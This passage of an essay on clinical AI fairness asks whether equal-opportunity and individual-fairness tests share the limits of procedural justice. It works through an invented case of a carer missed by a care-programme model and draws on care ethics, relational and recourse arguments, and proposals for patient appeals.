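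The students were not a very reliable standard either. Their agreement with one another was mostly between 0.2 and 0.4, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The advice a patient received therefore depended a good deal on which student read the case. More experienced clinicians might agree more often, but the research on nurses' triage ratings suggests that experience does not remove bias.

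Models are easier to test than nurses. A hospital can show a model 32 versions of the same message before any patient depends on it, whereas a nurse would soon notice the repetition. Hospitals considering a model for this work should run such tests on their own patients' messages, varying spelling and tone as well as race and gender, and compare the results with what their staff do now. They should also test whether the model asks questions, because it could give the same advice in all 32 versions without ever asking the man whose shifts had changed why he had stopped coming.

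## Whether the algorithmic tests inherit the limits of the principles

Care ethicists and proponents of narrative medicine criticised rules that people apply to patients. Equal opportunity and individual fairness are rules that people apply to models, so it is not obvious that the same criticisms apply to them. A critic has to explain how a limit of the principle of justice could also become a limit of the tests. This could happen because the tests have the same form, because they omit the same information, or because hospitals use them in the same way. The full argument has five premises:

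1. Procedural impartiality has three limits. A hospital can achieve it while giving everyone less than they are due, it ignores the circumstances of particular patients, and staff may stop paying attention once they have followed the rule.
2. Equal opportunity and individual fairness have the same form as procedural impartiality, because they only compare people with each other.
3. Both tests omit the same information about patients.
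4. Hospitals use the tests as they use impartial rules, in place of attention to patients.
5. A test that shares the cause of a limit also has the limit.

If all five premises are true, the tests have all three limits. The premises about form, information and use each support a different limit, so if one of these three is false, the argument can still support the other two limits.

The first premise is true of procedural impartiality but not of everything Beauchamp and Childress mean by justice, which also includes a decent minimum of health care and the fair-opportunity rule, so the tests might have limits that the full principle does not. The last premise is safe to assume for a test's form and information, which are part of the test, but less so for its use, because a hospital can change that without changing the test.

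### Denise and the care programme

Denise is 58 and has heart failure and diabetes. She lives with her son Mark, who is 24 and severely disabled and needs someone with him all day. Last year she missed five of her nine hospital appointments. Her hospital has a care programme with 160 places, which go to the patients with the highest scores from a model that estimates how likely each patient is to need it. Patients who miss appointments have fewer test results and diagnoses on file, so the model tends to give them low scores. Denise scores 20%, far too low for a place, although she needs one. (She and all the figures are invented.)

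The hospital first checks the model for equal opportunity. A careful review finds that 100 women and 100 men need the programme, and the model has picked out 70 of each, so it passes. Denise is one of the 30 women it missed, but the result doesn't distinguish her from the other 29. A nurse then suggests comparing people who look after a relative with everyone else. The model has found 9 of the 30 carers who need the programme (30%) and 131 of the other 170 patients (77%).

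That is a serious failure, and nobody could have discovered it by talking to Denise. But the test detected it only because a nurse thought to treat carers as a group and the hospital had a reliable record of need. If the hospital had used emergency admissions as the label, Denise might have counted as a true negative, because she stays away from hospital whenever nobody can sit with Mark.

To check individual fairness, the hospital compares Denise with two patients who are as ill as she is. Frank has also missed five appointments, because he felt well enough and went fishing instead. Paula has missed none. Denise and Frank score 20%, and Paula scores 60%. A similarity metric that counts attendance might put Denise at a distance of 0 from Frank and 0.5 from Paula. Her score differs from theirs by 0 and 0.4, and neither difference exceeds the corresponding distance, so the model passes.

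The hospital then changes the metric, replacing the attendance record with patients' answers about how breathless they get and what keeps them from coming. Denise and Paula are now only 0.1 apart, so a difference of 0.4 in their scores is too large and the model fails the test. Individual fairness can therefore detect the problem, but it does not determine how close Frank should be to the two women. He belongs close to both if places go by need, but not if they go by effort.

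A care-based review looks at what the staff did. Using Tronto's phases of care, a reviewer asks who noticed that Denise had stopped coming, who took responsibility, whether the help was competent, and whether anyone checked how it worked for her. The reviewer finds that a computer sent her the same letter five times and that each clinic assumed her GP would ring. The reviewer also finds that the programme meets at the hospital on weekday mornings, so a place would do Denise little good unless a nurse could visit her at home. Neither formal test examined the programme. However, the review does not identify the other 20 carers the model missed, and it gives no way to decide who should give up a place for Denise.

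In a narrative interview, a nurse asks Denise what the past year has been like. Denise says that Mark's day centre cut its hours in April, so he is now at home on Mondays, when the heart clinic runs. She also says she skips her water tablets whenever she takes him out, because she can't leave him to look for a toilet. That probably explains her swollen legs, and a doctor could change the timing of the dose. The record has no field for these reasons. But Denise might have told a brisker nurse that she had forgotten her appointments, and even the nurse who heard the full story would not know how many other carers have the same trouble.

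### What comparison leaves out

The two tests have the comparative form that the second premise describes. They leave out what the philosopher Joel Feinberg called non-comparative justice. For example, if judges sent every jaywalker to prison for ten years, they would treat jaywalkers equally but would still wrong each of them.

One explanation from sociology is that nearly all fairness tests are comparative because databases turn people into cases, each a row with the same columns as every other. This makes it easy to compare thousands of people, but it removes motives, constraints and the order of events, which we often need to judge what one person is due. People who object to a score on non-comparative grounds therefore tend to tell a story. For example, campaigners against counting medical debt in US credit scores describe someone rushed to hospital, perhaps unconscious, with no choice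 about the bill, and their complaint would stand even if there were only one such borrower.

Medical care draws on both comparisons between patients and close knowledge of individuals. The sociologist Carol Heimer found that doctors in neonatal intensive care compared each baby with the many others they had treated. Parents had usually never seen such a sick baby, but they watched their own hour by hour and sometimes had insights the doctors lacked.

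This argument is about which tests are easy to run on records, so it allows for exceptions. One exception is the minimum detection rate that Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell proposed, a non-comparative standard that auditors can check from ordinary records. It protects groups better than individuals, though. If the hospital required the model to find at least 70% of carers in need, the model could comply and still miss nine of the 30, including Denise.

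Non-comparative justice also depends less on people's stories in medicine than in a court or a credit bureau. Whether someone deserves punishment often depends on why she acted as she did, but Denise needs treatment for heart failure whatever her reasons for acting as she did. The hospital can establish this mostly from scans, blood tests and questions about her symptoms, and it needs her story mainly to work out how to help.

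The premise about form is therefore correct. But the resulting limit arises because the tests use only the comparative part of Beauchamp and Childress's principle and leave out the decent minimum, so it is misleading to call the limit inherited.

### What the record leaves out

In *Algorithmic injustice*, Birhane (2021) makes the broadest case that formal tests omit what matters about people. She places data science in a rationalist tradition, in which a detached observer looks for general laws. She contrasts this with a relational view, in which people become who they are, and come to know things, through their relationships with others. Her sources include Black feminist thought and ubuntu, a philosophy from sub-Saharan Africa. On this view, even a category such as "missed appointments" leaves something out, because categories "simplify and freeze nuanced and complex narratives".

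A fairness metric does not restore the detail about people that was lost when they were sorted into categories. Birhane wants people to ask first what a system is for and whom it harms, and to explain a pattern before using it to make predictions. *Precision justice* describes a similar response by the sociologist Ruha Benjamin to the study by Obermeyer and colleagues. Benjamin questioned the whole idea of assessing an individual's risk and called for tools that evaluate how institutions produce risk. Under her approach, Denise's hospital would have to examine its Monday clinic as well as her attendance.

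In *Against Relationality*, St Johns replies to Birhane and groups her paper with more than a century of complaints that Western society has become mechanised and mathematical. That history doesn't show that Birhane is wrong. But her advice suits some decisions better than others. A hospital has months to find out why carers miss appointments, whereas a nurse who gets a sepsis alert has to act quickly, and a good prediction can help her even if nobody fully understands the pattern behind it.

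The omission is also less permanent than the premise about information suggests, because neither test has to use bills and attendance records. The knee pain study used patients' own answers as the label, and the second metric in Denise's case used her answers too. Zimmermann and Lee-Stronach's complaint that algorithms treat unlike cases alike is partly about missing data, some of which a hospital can collect.

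Hospitals can reduce this limit by adding questions to their forms, but they cannot remove it, because no form could ask about everything. If the hospital added a box for carers, the model would have a record that Denise is one but still no information about the tablets. An interviewer can follow up an unexpected answer, whereas a form collects only answers to questions someone thought of in advance.

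### Measuring what a rule does

*Hammer or Measuring Tape?* reverses the argument about information. Heinrichs thinks procedural accounts of justice lack information that algorithmic tools can supply.

Heinrichs uses the example of accountability for reasonableness, Norman Daniels and James Sabin's account of how an organisation can limit care fairly. The organisation must publish its decisions and reasons, rely on reasons that fair-minded people accept as relevant, and allow appeals, and someone must make sure that it does so. Heinrichs objects that an organisation can rely only on relevant reasons and still adopt a rule that disadvantages a group nobody mentioned. Fair-minded people might well agree that attendance is relevant to a place on a programme, since patients who never attend don't benefit. But they would not know that an attendance rule excluded most carers until someone counted.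 Heinrichs therefore wants decision makers to measure how a rule affects different people when they choose it.

Heinrichs also thinks that a tool that leads to bad decisions can be good for measuring. In NarxCare, a US system for detecting the misuse of prescription drugs, using several prescribers, travelling a long way or paying in cash counts as a warning sign. Doctors began to consult it before prescribing painkillers, and this kept some people who lived far from specialists, or needed several, from getting adequate care. Heinrichs suggests that the same system could instead be used to identify people who have to work harder to get their medicines.

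Algorithmic recourse, another of his examples, is especially relevant to Denise. The term refers to what a person would have to do to reverse a model's decision, and the cost of doing it. Julius von Kügelgen and colleagues call a decision fair to an individual if this cost would have been the same had the person belonged to a different protected group. If attending three more appointments would get either Denise or Frank a place, Frank would give up three mornings' fishing, while Denise would have to pay a sitter $80 each time. She would not need to spend that $240 if she were not a carer.

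This measure detects a difference between Denise and Frank even though their scores are identical. It is still comparative, and someone has to decide that carers count as a protected group. But it measures a burden that a care ethicist would want the hospital to notice, which is good evidence that formal tests can account for people's circumstances.

Heinrichs overstates his case when he says that, without the risk score in the Obermeyer study and the scrutiny it received, people probably would not have identified the injustice behind it. Researchers could have compared bills with diagnoses, without any model, and found that Black patients had smaller bills than equally sick white patients. The example still supports his broader claim, because impartial counting exposed biased care.

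He admits that these tools cannot determine which criteria are just, and warns that unequal conditions influence what people think is worth measuring. For example, a hospital that never consulted carers might count Denise's bus fare but leave out the cost of her sitter.

### Is algorithmic fairness a category error?

The fourth premise is about hospitals. Villegas-Galaviz and Martin (2023), in *Moral distance, AI, and the ethics of care*, suggest why people who rely on algorithms might stop paying attention. People tend to behave less ethically towards those they do not see, and AI can increase this moral distance by removing face-to-face contact. Bureaucracy adds to it, because each person is responsible for only a small part of the decision. Their main example is Amazon, which rates delivery drivers automatically and fires them by email. An example closer to Denise's case is a student who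 has lower grades because she looks after relatives, and whose commitment an admissions model would overlook.

Villegas-Galaviz and Martin list "principlism" as a source of moral distance, but they mean blind attachment to guidelines. Beauchamp and Childress's method requires people to balance the principles in each case, so the criticism applies only to people who use them badly. Villegas-Galaviz and Martin also accept that distance can reduce favouritism, and they offer care ethics as an addition to existing work on AI ethics. Their argument is strongest where no human takes part in the decision. In Denise's hospital, the letters and the division of work between clinics created much of the distance, and both could have existed without a model.

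McCradden, Joshi and colleagues worry in *When Your Only Tool Is A Hammer* that people in health care will assume fair predictions have produced fair outcomes. Biology, prejudice and poor access to care are hard to separate as causes of inequality, so a correction to a model may not match the actual cause. The error might become apparent only long after doctors had made their decisions. McCradden and colleagues still consider the methods valuable for highlighting health inequalities. Nigam Shah similarly says in Stanford HAI's *When Algorithmic Fairness Fixes Fail* that it "might be wishful thinking" to expect correcting an estimate to correct who benefits.

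In *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, Narayanan (2025) goes further and argues that "Is this algorithm fair?" can be a question about the algorithm's statistical properties, in which case the answer has little bearing on what happens to people. It can also be a question about the whole decision-making system, including the staff and the organisation, and nobody can answer that by examining the algorithm.

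Much of Narayanan's evidence comes from outside medicine. Firms that sell software for screening job applicants advertise that it has passed bias audits, but he knows of none that has allowed an independent test of whether its software predicts job performance. One video tool gave the same recording a much higher score after someone digitally added a bookshelf to the background. In Kentucky, introducing risk scores for bail benefited white defendants more than Black defendants. Judges in mostly white rural counties relaxed their bail decisions more than judges in racially mixed urban areas.

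These examples show that passing a fairness test does not guarantee fair treatment, but "category error" is too strong. Equal opportunity compares rates, and a hospital can also compare the rates at which patients actually get help. Suppose that only 4 of the 9 carers the model selected can attend on weekday mornings, while 120 of the 131 other patients it selected do. Then 13% of carers in need get help (4 of 30), compared with 71% of everyone else in need (120 of 170). This gap is wider than the one in the model's selections, which suggests that the timetable adds to the disparity. This check also fits Grote and Keeling's view that the fairness of final decisions is what matters morally.

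In a textbook on fairness, Narayanan and his co-authors describe all fairness metrics as at best diagnostics, which may alert people to discrimination in the overall system but should never become constraints to satisfy. This is good advice about how to use the tests, and it assumes that they can be informative.

It is less clear how hospitals use fairness tests in practice. *A scoping review and evidence gap analysis of clinical AI fairness* defines AI fairness as the absence of AI bias, and a hospital that took this literally might stop looking for unfairness once its model had passed. But many models may never have been tested. Chakradeo and colleagues report that developers are expected to address fairness under TRIPOD+AI, a guideline for publishing prediction models, but that adherence to such guidelines has historically been very poor.

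The premise about use is therefore a plausible warning, but whether it describes what happens in hospitals is unproven. Abandoning the tests would not solve the problem either, because staff can neglect patients even when no model is used. As Paulus and Kent argue, replacing an algorithm with a human decision maker only makes unfairness harder to see.

### Which limits carry over

The table also includes two criticisms from outside the five premises. Chambers points out that whoever writes up a case influences the verdict, and Carse charges that detached reasoning leads to poor care.

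| Limit | Equal opportunity | Individual fairness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Everyone may get less than they are due | Carries over, though hospitals can add a minimum rate for each group | Carries over, since a model that refuses everyone passes |
| Particular circumstances drop out | Carries over unless the hospital records them and compares the groups they define | Carries over unless the metric includes them |
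| Whoever describes the case influences the verdict | Carries over through the choice of label and groups | Carries over through the choice of metric |
| Staff stop paying attention once they have followed the rule | Depends on the hospital | Depends on the hospital |
| Detached reasoning makes for poor care | Does not carry over, because the test audits a model and does not guide a nurse | Does not carry over, for the same reason |

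### Reasons and equal standing

In *Beyond bias and discrimination*, Giovanola and Tiribelli (2022) argue that fairness in health care should include a right to justification, an idea they take from the philosopher Rainer Forst. Forst holds that relations should exist only if they can be adequately justified to the people involved. Giovanola and Tiribelli argue that respecting persons includes respecting them as particular individuals, with their own attachments and projects. A hospital should therefore tell patients what information went into their profile and which correlations led to the result, and let them contest it. If the hospital cannot give reasons when asked, policymakers should prohibit the system.

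They also propose that a system offer extra help only if the patient explicitly asks for it or has a properly recognised need. One elderly person may need help with an online application, while another would resent being assumed to need it. They suggest learning about such differences through semi-structured interviews that do not feed into anyone's profile.

This would help Denise a good deal. If the hospital told her that missed appointments had lowered her score, she could explain about Mark and supply the missing information where its absence did harm. But she would have to find time to ask. A patient who has never heard of the programme cannot ask why they didn't get a place, so the hospital would do better to send its reasons without being asked.

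Kong (2025), in *What Is the Point of Equality in Machine Learning Fairness?*, objects that most fairness research implicitly aims at distributing benefits and burdens equally. This leaves out relational equality, in which people treat each other as equals and no group ranks above another. Kong distinguishes allocative harms, such as losing money or a place on a programme, from representational harms, such as reinforcing a stereotype. Unequal distribution explains why allocative harms are wrong, but not why representational harms are.

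One of Kong's examples is a study that attributed female Uber drivers' lower earnings to experience, speed and location rather than discrimination. Critics replied that customer harassment makes some women quit before they gain experience, and that safety fears keep women from the more lucrative routes. Clinic attendance can hide an unequal burden in the same way.

If Denise's notes call her "non-compliant", staff may treat her as irresponsible even after she gets a place, and neither fairness test would detect this. *Not all biases are bad* adds that dismissing people's concerns about an algorithm can itself be unjust. Relational equality therefore adds to the tests, but it does not determine how a hospital should share out 160 places, and Kong wants to combine it with fair distribution. It also requires less than care ethics does, since staff could regard carers as full equals without learning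 about Denise's tablets.

### Participation and appeals

Another proposal is to involve patients in designing and checking models. *Ethical Responsibility in Medical AI*, a literature review, describes calls to include affected communities in design and validation. *Relational ontologies of AI and the technoethics of social isolation in psychosis* argues for involving people with psychosis, and says developers should treat their experiences as stories, not as data to be mined. Birhane adds that the people a system harms most are better placed than its designers to recognise the harm.

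Her claim is partly right. Denise knows why she missed her appointments, and a panel that included carers would probably have suggested comparing carers with other patients. But Denise could not have known from her own experience that the model found 30% of carers and 77% of everyone else. Recruiting the panel is also difficult, because the carers with the heaviest responsibilities are the least able to attend. A hospital that was serious about including them would hold meetings by phone or pay for sitters.

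An appeal to a clinician would let Denise explain herself to someone who can act. Narayanan thinks many harms from automated decisions come from the lack of such protections, especially when governments use algorithms to accuse people of welfare fraud. In the Netherlands, one such system led to a scandal that brought down the government. Organisations tend to resist appeals because appeals need staff, and saving on staff is a major reason for automating decisions.

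Hearing appeals could take a care programme little staff time. If 60 patients appeal and each conversation takes 20 minutes, a nurse needs 20 hours. Interviewing all 2,000 patients on a hospital's list would take more than 650. But the patients who appeal will probably be those with time and confidence. The nurse could instead ring everyone whose score is low mainly because of missed appointments. Calling 90 such patients would take 30 hours. The hospital would be using the result of the equal opportunity test to decide whom to interview, and the nurse could find out things that no test would detect, like the skipped tablets.

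The hospital would also need to hold back a few places for the nurse to offer and decide how to award them, because if all 160 are full, Denise can have one only if somebody else loses it. The hospital should then check whether appeals from carers succeed as often as appeals from other patients with the same need, because a nurse who hears many appeals may come to favour patients who tell their stories well.
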